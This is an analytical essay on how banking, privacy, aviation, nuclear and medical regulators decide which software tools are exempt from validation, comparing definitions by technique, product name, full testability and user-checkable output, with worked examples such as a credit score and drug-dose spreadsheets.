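The word "complex" is new, and the agencies don't define it. A regression with three inputs produces an estimate, but a bank could argue that it isn't complex and so isn't a model. The agencies already treat complexity as one of the factors that increase a model's risk and the effort it deserves, so a simple model would get lighter treatment anyway. Including complexity in the definition as well could exempt a simple model entirely.

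A worse side effect of excluding rule-based software is that rules with less evidence behind them can get less scrutiny. Suppose a lending manager invents a rule to refuse anyone who has moved house twice in three years. If no theory or data supports the rule, it may fall outside the guidance for that reason. An analyst who tests the same idea on past loans and builds the result into a statistical score is more likely to have produced a model under the guidance.

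The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, addressed this problem in SS1/23, its 2023 statement on model risk. It recognises that some deterministic methods, such as decision rules, will not count as models. But if such a method is complex and materially affects business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant model controls. The bank can still decide not to apply them, but it has to consider what the method does first and cannot exclude it just because it is a rule.

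The US agencies excluded generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". This is almost the reverse of the Commission's approach, which treats long use as a sign that a tool is simple. If a bank used a version of the record summariser to condense loan files, the guidance would not cover it because it is too new, though it could cover a plain credit score. The agencies left each bank to work out its own controls for such tools and did not call them safe, so the exclusion postpones the question of how to validate generative AI.

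This matters less than under the old guidance, because the new text is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve and its partners promise not to criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

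### Naming the exempt products

A list of names is easier to use than a list of techniques. A shop owner who has never heard of regression can see that a spreadsheet is on the list. California and Colorado both have such lists in their rules on automated decision-making technology, and New York City's law on hiring tools has a similar one. The two states' rules mainly require businesses to tell people about automated decisions and give them some way to challenge the result, and California also requires risk assessments from some businesses. These rules aren't about validation as such, but they raise the same problem of deciding which tools to leave out.

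The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* excluded firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators, databases, spreadsheets and several other tools from automated decision-making technology. The exclusion applied only if the tool did not execute a decision, replace human decision-making or substantially facilitate it. The draft also forbade businesses to use the listed tools to get around the rules. A company that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss, for example, would be using automated decision-making technology.

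The final version is narrower. The agency's board adopted the regulations in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that already use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. The listed tools are now exempt if they "do not replace human decisionmaking", according to the final text quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*. The final text drops the part about facilitating decisions and a spreadsheet example, though the National Law Review still reads the definition as covering spreadsheets that replace human decisions.

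With this condition, the list hardly changes what the rules cover. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a spreadsheet is covered only if it does that, even though spreadsheets are on the list. The list may reassure businesses, much as the thermometer exemption was meant to reassure lawyers, and it does little harm. The agency refused a commenter's request to put the term "AI" back into the definition, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules cover any technology that uses computation to replace human decisions, with or without AI.

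The real line in California is therefore human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a person counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

This test is meant to stop a business from escaping the rules by having a clerk approve whatever the computer suggests. It may be hard to enforce when a clerk could change the decision and looks at every file, but almost always agrees with the score. Wyrick Robbins also asks whether a tool "replaces" human decision-making if the business automated the decision from the start, since no human ever made it.

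Colorado's list has fewer conditions. The state's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, which never took effect, exempted calculators, databases and spreadsheets unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. In May 2026 the governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops that exception. The new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about someone, if the output materially influences a consequential decision in an area such as lending, jobs, housing or health care. It exempts calculators and databases outright, but exempts spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning or language models.

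The Colorado General Assembly evidently realised that "spreadsheet" no longer describes a technique, since some spreadsheet programs now include language models. The same is true of "database", since some databases can train and run a machine-learning model inside a query, but the law attaches no condition to databases. The law also doesn't define "calculator", so a vendor could sell landlords a web page that turns an applicant's income, rent and payment history into a risk score and call it an affordability calculator.

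A judge might not accept that, because the law's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and lawmakers could be found to have meant an ordinary arithmetic calculator. The vendor would reply that lawmakers knew how to add a condition, since they added one for spreadsheets. This dispute wouldn't arise in California, where a calculator that makes the decision loses its exemption.

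Excluding software by name can also produce the opposite result from excluding it by technique. Colorado's list exempts spam filtering, while the European Commission uses an email spam filter as its first example of an AI system that learns from labelled data. Both results make sense given what the filter is used for. Colorado's lawmakers were probably thinking of junk mail, and the EU attaches few or no duties to a spam filter.

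The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date. The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by then, and the latest draft includes a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. The US Chamber of Commerce wants that presumption narrowed (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

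### One credit score built three ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants for small loans using three facts: whether they have missed a payment in the past year, whether they have held the same job for five years, and whether they own their home. The lender fits a logistic regression to its past loans. The regression adds weights on a scale called log-odds, which converts to a probability of default. An applicant starts at −2. A missed payment adds 1.2, a long-held job subtracts 0.8, and owning a home subtracts 0.6. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 8%.

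A colleague finds log-odds confusing and turns the weights into points by multiplying them by 50 and reversing the signs. A missed payment subtracts 60 points, a long-held job adds 40 and owning a home adds 30. Anyone with at least 30 points gets a loan. The table fits on a card and gives the same decisions as the regression. For example, a homeowner with a new job and no missed payments has a predicted default risk of 6.9%, scores 30 points and is accepted. An applicant with a missed payment, a long-held job and a home has a risk of 10%, scores 10 points and is refused.

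Finally, the lender trains a small neural network on the same loans. Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant. Suppose the network accepts and refuses the same kinds as the other two versions. All three versions then treat every possible applicant identically, so they do the same good and harm, but the schemes classify them differently.

| Scheme | Points table | Logistic regression | Neural network |
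|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside if people chose the points, arguably inside if the points came from data | Disputed | Inside |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Outside if it is only simple arithmetic or rules with no theory behind them | Inside if it counts as complex | Inside, unless three inputs make it too simple |
| UK SS1/23 | May not be a model, but could still need controls if complex and important | Inside | Inside |
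| California | Inside if no human is involved in the decision | Same | Same |
| Colorado | Inside if it materially influences the decision, unless it is an exempt calculator or spreadsheet | Same, but the spreadsheet exemption is doubtful | Same, but the spreadsheet exemption is unavailable |

Whether the points table counts as AI under the EU AI Act depends on how it was made. This lender's table came from a regression, so its rules were not "defined solely by natural persons". If a manager at another bank had guessed the same three numbers, that table would probably not be AI. The classification matters because the Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, subject to the exceptions in Article 6(3). The lender that used data could therefore have to show that its table works, while the manager who guessed might not.

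The 2026 bank guidance treats the two tables in a similar way. The guessed one has no statistical theory behind it and is easy to dismiss as arithmetic. The derived one is harder to classify because using it takes only simple arithmetic, but its points come from a statistical estimate. A bank that wanted less work could classify it as simple arithmetic. Converting a regression into points takes only a few minutes, so excluding tools based on the technique they use in their final form encourages people to convert them and skip the validation.

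California's is the only scheme that treats all three versions alike, because its rules depend on the part a person plays in the decision. The National Law Review includes basic rule-based credit scoring among the technologies those rules can cover. In practice, many lenders' scores will fall outside them because the underlying privacy law exempts much of the personal information that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover. Colorado's law covers data that California's rules leave out, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

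Colorado also comes close to treating the points table, the regression and the neural network alike, unless the lender puts the score in a spreadsheet. In that case, the neural network loses the exemption because it uses machine learning, but the points table could keep it if a person has to analyse the result. Whether the regression keeps it depends on whether logistic regression is machine learning, a term Colorado's law doesn't define. The argument between ICCL and the Commission could therefore recur in Colorado, over a condition that lawmakers added to make the list more precise.

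Technique still affects risk. Real neural networks seldom have only three inputs. A network that takes in hundreds of facts about each applicant can combine them in ways its developers never considered, and it may treat two nearly identical people differently for no good reason. A points table with hundreds of rows can also be wrong, but each fact always changes the score by the same amount, so a loan officer can see how each one affected the result.

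That difference matters under the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August and since revised. A business has to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and it breaks the law if it can't explain them accurately. A lender that already sends the notice required by federal credit law doesn't have to repeat most of this. Any other business would find the duty easy to meet with the points table and possibly very hard with a large network. The drafters got that result by requiring an explanation, without having to mention either technique. A business using the small network with eight possible applicants could also meet the requirement, since anyone can write out all eight of the network's answers.

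## Judging complexity by whether a device can be fully tested

Checking all eight of the small loan network's answers tests it completely. Safety engineers consider a device simple if it can be tested completely, whatever it is called and however it works. Aviation and nuclear regulators both use versions of this criterion. A widely used standard for industrial safety equipment uses a related criterion, based on how well engineers know the ways a device can break.

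### Counting the cases

A circuit with 20 yes-or-no inputs and no memory has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible cases. A test rig that tries a million cases a second can test them all in about one second. Adding memory multiplies the number of cases, because the output may then depend on what the circuit has stored. Ten bits of memory can hold 1,024 different values, and any of them could occur with any input. That makes about a billion cases, which would take about 18 minutes to test.

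The 18 minutes assume that the tester can set the memory to any value and read it afterwards. If the memory is sealed inside a chip, the tester can reach a given value only by feeding in the right inputs in the right order. Suppose the ten bits count alarms, and a mistake in the design silences the alarm when the count returns to zero after 1,023. A tester who restarts the device before each trial will never see this happen. Trying every possible sequence of inputs would eventually reveal it, but the number of sequences soon gets out of hand:

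| What the tester tries | Number of tests | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yes-or-no inputs, no memory | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| The same inputs with each value of a ten-bit memory | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes |
| Every sequence of two inputs | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| Every sequence of three inputs | 1.15 quintillion | 36,500 years |
| One 64-bit input, no memory | 18.4 quintillion | 585,000 years |

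64-bit inputs are common because spreadsheet programs typically store each number in 64 bits. A dose spreadsheet has one for the patient's weight alone. Even a rig a million times faster would need seven months to test every value of one such input, and adding a second would multiply the work by 18.4 quintillion.

The number of inputs can also make a device look harder to test than it is. If the 20 inputs feed two independent circuits of ten inputs each, the tester needs only 1,024 cases for each circuit, or 2,048 in total. An engineer therefore has to look at how the parts connect before deciding whether a complete test is feasible.

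### Simple hardware in aircraft

The distinction between simple and complex electronic hardware in aircraft comes from *DO-254*, a standard that the aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2000. It counts an item as simple if a comprehensive set of tests and analyses, "appropriate to the design assurance level", can ensure that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. The level reflects how much harm a failure could do.

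The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened the definition for custom chips in its 2022 advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*. A chip is simple only if an assessment of its design shows that engineers can verify it with a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses". The tests and analyses must ensure that the chip works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". The European regulator, EASA, uses almost the same wording in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

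To decide whether a chip is simple, the maker considers how many functions and interfaces it has, how simple they are and whether they work independently. For digital designs, the maker also counts the clocks, the stored states and the possible moves between them. Any chip that doesn't qualify as simple is complex. The FAA warns that a device built entirely from simple parts may still be complex, which makes sense because the parts can interact.

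The FAA judges whether a device is simple or complex by its design, regardless of how the maker verifies it. Under DO-254's definition, a maker could in theory call a complicated chip simple after verifying it exhaustively with a formal proof. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) explains that such a chip remains complex. A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to write down, and reviewers who can understand the whole design have a better chance of noticing that one is missing.

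The FAA is also more lenient than counting input combinations would suggest. It lists a 32-bit microcontroller, a small computer whose parts communicate in a plain, fixed way, as an example of a simple off-the-shelf chip. Adding two 32-bit numbers involves 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, so nobody has tried them all. But engineers can see from the circuit that it adds each pair of digits in the same way, so they can test a sample and use analysis to cover the rest.

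The maker of a simple custom chip still has to define its functions, verify them completely, track versions and check that the finished chips match the design. But the maker can skip much of the paperwork required for complex chips and several of the FAA's objectives. One of these objectives is to validate every requirement, which in aviation means checking that the requirement is correct and complete.

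This omission is odd because testing against a requirement can't show that the requirement was right. The FAA itself calls a correct and complete set of requirements the "cornerstone of the development assurance process". The best defence of the exemption is that a simple chip's functions may come directly from requirements the maker has already validated for the surrounding equipment. Where they don't, the exemption removes a check that complete testing can't replace.

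### Complete testing in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has several copies of its most important safety systems in case one fails. If all the copies run the same software, one hidden defect could disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its reviewers how to deal with this risk in Branch Technical Position 7-19.

Complete testing is one way for an applicant to eliminate the risk from further consideration. In an earlier version, the NRC (2012) required the system to be "sufficiently simple" for tests to cover "every possible combination of inputs and every possible sequence of device states". The current version, the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), is more detailed. The tests have to include:

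- every combination and every sequence of inputs, apart from unused inputs that the system can force into a safe state;
- the whole range of any analogue input, including defined readings above and below the normal range;
- every path that the logic can take;
- every change of state among the operating modes.

The applicant has to set the expected results in advance and check every output. The tested system also has to represent the installed one accurately.

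An applicant who passes doesn't have to analyse what the plant would do if that defect disabled every copy at once, or provide a different kind of backup for that failure. The NRC's other safety requirements still apply.

Taken literally, the criteria are impossible to meet, because a sequence of inputs can always be one step longer and a voltage can take infinitely many values within any range. In practice, an applicant has to argue that a finite set of tests is enough, for example because the device converts each voltage into one of 4,096 steps and stores nothing older than the last reading. The NRC allows such arguments by having reviewers judge testing methods case by case.

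The NRC accepts that nobody can fully test digital control systems, apart from a few relatively simple designs. Its full-testing criterion therefore wrongly exempts few systems, but most systems fail it, including many that have no defect. Failing matters less than it might, because applicants can instead build the copies of a system in different ways so that they don't share defects, or show that the plant could cope if the copies failed together.

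### Knowing how a device breaks

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts hardware into Type A and Type B. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen, paraphrases three conditions for Type A: engineers know all the ways the device can fail, know how it will behave when it does, and have enough data on past failures. A device that misses any of these is Type B.

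A Type A device needs less redundancy because engineers have more reason to trust the estimates of how often it fails. The redundancy required also depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that either put the system in a safe state or are dangerous but detected in time. Suppose a sensor fails 1,000 times. In 300 cases it shuts the process down safely, in 400 it fails dangerously but an alarm alerts the operators in time, and in 300 the dangerous failure goes unnoticed. Its safe failure fraction is (300 + 400) / 1,000, or 70%.

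At 70%, a single Type A sensor can meet the second of the standard's four safety levels. A Type B sensor needs a second sensor alongside it to meet that level, so that the system still works after one dangerous fault. Below 60%, a single Type A device can still meet the lowest level, but a single Type B device can't meet any. Above 99%, the limits are the same for both types.

A device can therefore be Type A without being fully testable. A valve can stop at any position between open and closed, so nobody could test every position, but it is usually Type A because it has no software and engineers know how valves fail. Lundteigen puts most controllers in Type B because their software makes it impossible to be sure of every way they could fail.

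Assessors sometimes use a shorter definition. In a report on a device that drives valves and alarms, Schulze and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe Type B as a "complex" element that uses microcontrollers or programmable logic. This definition is quicker to apply, but it classifies elements by the technology they use, so it could put a tiny program with four possible inputs in the same class as a large control system.

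| Scheme | What makes a device simple | What its maker can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, AC 20-152A | Engineers can verify the design completely with tests and analyses | Much of the design paperwork and several objectives, including separate validation of each requirement |
| NRC, Position 7-19 | The applicant has tested every case and checked every output | Analysis of one kind of shared failure, and a different backup for it |
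| IEC 61508, Type A | Engineers know how it fails and have enough data on its failures | Some of the redundant hardware |

The distinction between Type A and Type B is likely to survive the standard's next revision, because the IEC's draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps a separate table for each type. The new edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. According to the IEC, it will also clarify how artificial intelligence fits within the standard's scope.

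### What can replace a complete test

Testing a random sample of cases saves time but can easily miss a rare fault. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide certain numbers wrongly because some entries were missing from a table on the chip. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a million random tests would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of finding it.

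Formal proof covers every case without trying each one. The phenytoin spreadsheet, for example, multiplies a child's weight by 18. A larger weight always gives a larger dose, so for any weight up to 80 kilograms the dose can't exceed 18 × 80, or 1,440 milligrams. For a circuit, an engineer can give a program the design and a property it should have, and the program looks for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

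A proof about a device is reliable only if the description it starts from matches the real device, the proving program works properly, and someone has chosen the right property to prove. The phenytoin proof also depends on the weight being in kilograms. A weight in pounds resulted in an overdose of 792 milligrams, which the proof does not rule out because it is well below the proven limit.

Another option is to restrict the inputs. A spreadsheet that accepts any 64-bit number for weight and for kidney function has too many cases to test. If it accepts only weights from 1 to 150 kilograms in steps of 0.1, and whole-number kidney readings from 5 to 150, it has 1,491 × 146, or 217,686, cases. A computer can test them all in less than a second.

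This assumes that the spreadsheet rejects everything else and that no patient falls outside the limits. Someone also has to supply 217,686 correct answers to compare with the results. The usual solution is to write a second program, but if both programmers misread the dosing guideline in the same way, both programs will give the same wrong doses.

Engineers can also separate out a small, fully testable part and let it override the rest of the system. For example, a complicated program might calculate the dose, while a simple limiter blocks anything above 1,500 milligrams. The NRC mentions a similar arrangement, in which a timer that doesn't depend on the main software puts the equipment in a safe state.

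The limiter has to work independently of the program it guards, and it needs a safe action to take. Shutting down is usually an option for a reactor, but not for an aircraft in flight. The limiter also protects only against errors it can detect. It would catch a misplaced decimal point that gave an adult 10,000 milligrams, but would let through the child's dose of 792 milligrams.

### A complete test against the wrong specification

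Even a complete test is only verification, so it would not have caught the phenytoin spreadsheet's confusion of pounds with kilograms.

A breath-alcohol analyser can also pass a complete test of its electronics and still give wrong results. Analysers in the United States commonly calculate blood alcohol by multiplying the amount of alcohol in the same volume of breath by 2,100. The true ratio varies between people and over time. The test would confirm that the analyser multiplies correctly, but not that 2,100 is the right ratio for a particular driver.

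The NRC noted in 2012 that some so-called software errors come from requirements that don't represent the actual process, and gave this as a reason to build backups in different ways. But in the same document it exempted fully tested systems from needing a different backup, even though testing would not reveal such an error. Lundteigen points out that even a perfectly reliable device is unsafe if it doesn't suit its purpose, such as a level sensor that can't measure the true level in a particular tank.

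Testability is therefore a good reason to excuse a tool from further verification, but not from validation. A hospital that had tested all 217,686 cases of its dose spreadsheet could reasonably stop checking the arithmetic, but someone would still have to look at the scales on the ward.

### Why learned models fail the criterion

A language model that summarises patient records can be deterministic if its operator turns off the random choice of words, but nobody could test it on every possible input. If the model recognises 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs containing only 20 of them, and a patient's record may contain thousands.

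Having too many inputs to test is only part of the problem. A 32-bit adder has too many as well, but engineers can read its design to work out how it will handle the ones they haven't tried. They can learn much less from inspecting a large learned model, because nobody wrote its rules and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights acting together. A summariser that handles one record well may leave out a serious allergy from another that looks much the same.

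Learned models also tend to lack a complete specification. Developers often use machine learning because they can't write down the right answer for every case. This is true even of the loan network with eight possible inputs. The lender can test it completely by listing its answer to each input, but still needs evidence about borrowers to know whether homeowners with new jobs will repay.

Formal proof can do more for neural networks than exhaustive testing can. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to simple linear equations, so a program can check a property exactly. But a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one.

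In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford showed that a program could skip most of these patterns, because within a limited range of inputs many units are always active or always inactive. They studied networks with five inputs and 300 units each, from a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. They proved, among other things, that the network will not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

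Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove something narrower, such as that slightly changing the pixels of one picture will not change its label. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't apply to other pictures.

Larger proofs would help most with tools whose requirements people can write as mathematics, such as "Never advise that the way is clear when an aircraft is approaching". A more powerful proving program wouldn't be enough to verify the record summariser, because nobody can yet write "Leave out nothing that this patient's doctor needs to know" as mathematics.

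### Aviation rules for machine learning

Large learned models fit badly even into the FAA's class of complex devices. For chips whose failure could do the most harm, the FAA expects makers to trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. In a neural network, meeting a requirement such as recognising a runway in rain may depend on most of the weights, and there is no separate part for a reviewer to inspect.

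A joint committee of SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE has been working on this problem since 2019. Its main standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft opened for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming that month to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since moved the target to 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft.

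A neural network can be fully deterministic once its maker has fixed its weights and installed it on suitable hardware. EUROCAE's page for the committee is therefore misleading about many of the systems involved when it describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other aircraft software lacks. Engineers still find these networks hard to certify because they can't predict the output for inputs they haven't tried.

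European regulators are also writing rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published proposal NPA 2025-07, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that the public had three months to comment and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA based the work on its earlier guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, so rules for the most autonomous systems will probably come later.

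EASA's approach, which doesn't depend on complete testing, combines an analysis of the system's trustworthiness with assurance of how developers built it, attention to the people who use it, and measures to reduce any remaining risk. Developers must also define the conditions under which the learned part will operate. For a camera that finds runways, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and a list of approved airports.

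Defining the conditions reduces the number of possible cases, as restricting the inputs of a dose spreadsheet does, but it leaves too many to test them all. The spreadsheet's limits leave 217,686 cases, and a computer can try every one. Daylight at an approved airport still allows too many different pictures to count, so the developer has to test a sample and argue that it represents the rest. The aircraft also needs a way to recognise when conditions have changed, for example when fog has reduced visibility to three kilometres. The pilot then needs another way to find the runway.

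## Judging opacity by whether the user can check the output

A tool that nobody can test completely may still give answers that its user can check one at a time. The UK medicines regulator draws the line for clinical calculators on this basis, and US law exempts some medical software for a similar reason. A doctor who can see why a program recommends a drug should notice when the reason is bad. In experiments, though, people often miss errors even when they have everything they need to find them.

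### Four criteria for decision support software

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses information or advice about a patient. In 2016 Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the text on govinfo, the US government's archive of official publications, a software function qualifies if its maker intends it to:

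- work without acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from systems such as heart monitors;
- display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
- support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
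- enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

A function that meets all four criteria isn't a device, so the FDA's device rules don't apply to it. This is a larger concession than ordinary thermometers get, since their makers still have to validate them.

Only the fourth criterion deals with opacity. The first two sort software by its inputs. For example, a single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The third depends on who receives the advice and what kind of advice it is.

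### What a doctor should be able to review

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA recommends four steps for meeting the fourth criterion:

1. State the software's purpose, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for.
2. Identify the information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it matters and how good it has to be.
3. Describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the general approach, the data and the results of any clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether they apply to the patients at hand.
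4. Show the relevant facts about the particular patient with each output, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

A maker can use another method if it also lets the professional review the basis of the advice.

Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in what they disclose to the doctor. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for similar patients. It meets the fourth criterion because the doctor gets the full study reports and can see which studies matched the patient most closely. Another program ranks treatments for depression in the same way, but it is a device because the doctor doesn't get the full reports or see which studies matched most closely. The two programs could run almost identical code, and the second program's maker could probably avoid regulation by disclosing more. That is a better incentive than rewarding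 a lender for converting a regression into a points table.

The third step also means that a maker who follows the guidance needs some validation results to describe. The exemption mostly changes who judges them. Each doctor is supposed to read a summary of the evidence and decide whether it is good enough, instead of an FDA reviewer reading the evidence once.

Congress allowed the FDA to resume regulating an exempt function. To do so, the agency must find that using the function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It must consider, among other factors, whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. But this power is only useful if somebody notices the harm, and the device rules don't require the maker of an exempt function to report failures.

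### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter, mainly because of how the agency interpreted the third criterion. Software failed that criterion if it supported urgent decisions, gave one specific answer instead of a list, or calculated a patient's risk of a disease. The agency's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. It thought people would accept a single answer more readily than a list and would check less when hurried.

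The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the agency had added conditions "found nowhere in the statutory language". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports similar criticisms from others, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee. The criticism is fair for the condition on single answers, since a recommendation can consist of one option. It is weaker for the condition on urgent decisions, because a doctor without time to review the basis of a recommendation can't do so, whatever the software displays.

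The 2026 revision roughly follows that distinction. It moves the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion and keeps the rule that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails, because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation".

A single specific answer still fails the third criterion. But if "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise qualifies, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that this has the same result for developers as a wider exemption, except that the agency can change its mind.

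The same discretion now covers some risk scores. The FDA's example is a score that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts problems in the next 24 hours doesn't qualify, and neither does one that uses genetic variants without established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that these examples don't show where the boundary lies between 24 hours and the indefinite future.

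The FDA also asks for less disclosure in the revision. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the advice. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic, and warns makers against overloading the user with information.

### A formula, a secret score and a language model

Oncologists commonly calculate the dose of carboplatin, a cancer drug, with a published formula. They add 25 to the patient's kidney filtration rate and multiply the result by a target level of exposure to the drug. For a rate of 60 and a target of 5, the dose is 5 × (60 + 25), or 425 milligrams. If a program displays the formula and both inputs, a pharmacist can check the answer in a few seconds. Such a program easily meets the fourth criterion, though it may have to rely on the FDA's discretion because it gives a single answer.

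The phenytoin spreadsheet is even simpler, but it probably fails this test when a child is having a seizure, because the decision is urgent. The FDA treats a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients as a device partly because of such urgency and partly because the user is a patient rather than a professional. Other FDA policies may still excuse a simple calculator from device requirements.

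Review by the user can catch input errors that even complete testing of the software can't. A nurse who sees only "792 mg" has little reason to question it. If the screen shows "44 kg × 18 mg/kg = 792 mg", the nurse may look at the small child in the bed and realise that 44 is the weight in pounds.

Suppose a company sells a score that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days. The score adds points for age, kidney function and earlier admissions, but the company keeps the points for each factor secret. The FDA expects adequate background information "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". Under the 2026 wording, the company could argue that it has done enough by naming the inputs, describing the data and studies, and listing the factors that most affected each patient's score. A doctor could then notice that the kidney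 reading was a month old, but not that the company had mistakenly given ten points for something that deserved one.

A language model that cites its sources seems much more open. If a record summariser links each sentence to the note it came from, a doctor can click on "moderate narrowing of the heart valve" and find that the cardiologist wrote "severe". But the links don't show what the summary left out. Most errors in the test by Kahl and colleagues were omissions, so links would have helped with only a small share of the errors.

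A model that recommends treatments can cite three sound studies and leave out a fourth that contradicts them. It may also not have based its recommendation on the studies it cites. A carboplatin dose calculator can show the formula that produced the dose, but a language model's explanation is more text generated by the model. A doctor can still check whether a cited study supports the recommendation, and that may be enough to act on.

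| Tool | What the user can check | What the user is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published dosing formula | The inputs, the arithmetic and the published source | A mistake in the source |
| Proprietary risk score | The inputs and whatever the owner discloses | A wrong weight in the formula |
| Language model with citations | Whether each statement matches its source | Facts or studies that the model left out |

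### Secrecy without complexity

The secret score is opaque only because its owner won't publish it. The patent-scoring tool in *Jackson v. Nuvasive* may have been opaque for the same reason. Defendants have also had trouble getting access to the source code of breath-alcohol analysers.

US courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider Eric Loomis's score when sentencing him, although the company that made COMPAS treated the way it weighed the factors as a trade secret. The court required future scores to come with a written warning about their limits, but a judge who reads the warning still can't check the score.

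Secrecy needs a different remedy from complexity. If a risk score is opaque because its points are secret, publishing them would let any doctor recalculate it. Publication wouldn't help much with a language model, because a doctor could learn almost nothing from its billions of weights. If the score's owner has a good commercial reason to keep the formula secret, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence. That would be a reasonable form of validation, though it wouldn't meet a criterion based on review by the user.

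The FDA is considering confidential disclosure for language models. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), model developers could voluntarily file details of their training data and known failures with the agency, and device makers could refer to the file without seeing it. The FDA acknowledges in the paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Refusing exemptions to secret tools would increase that incentive.

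### Reviewing in two minutes

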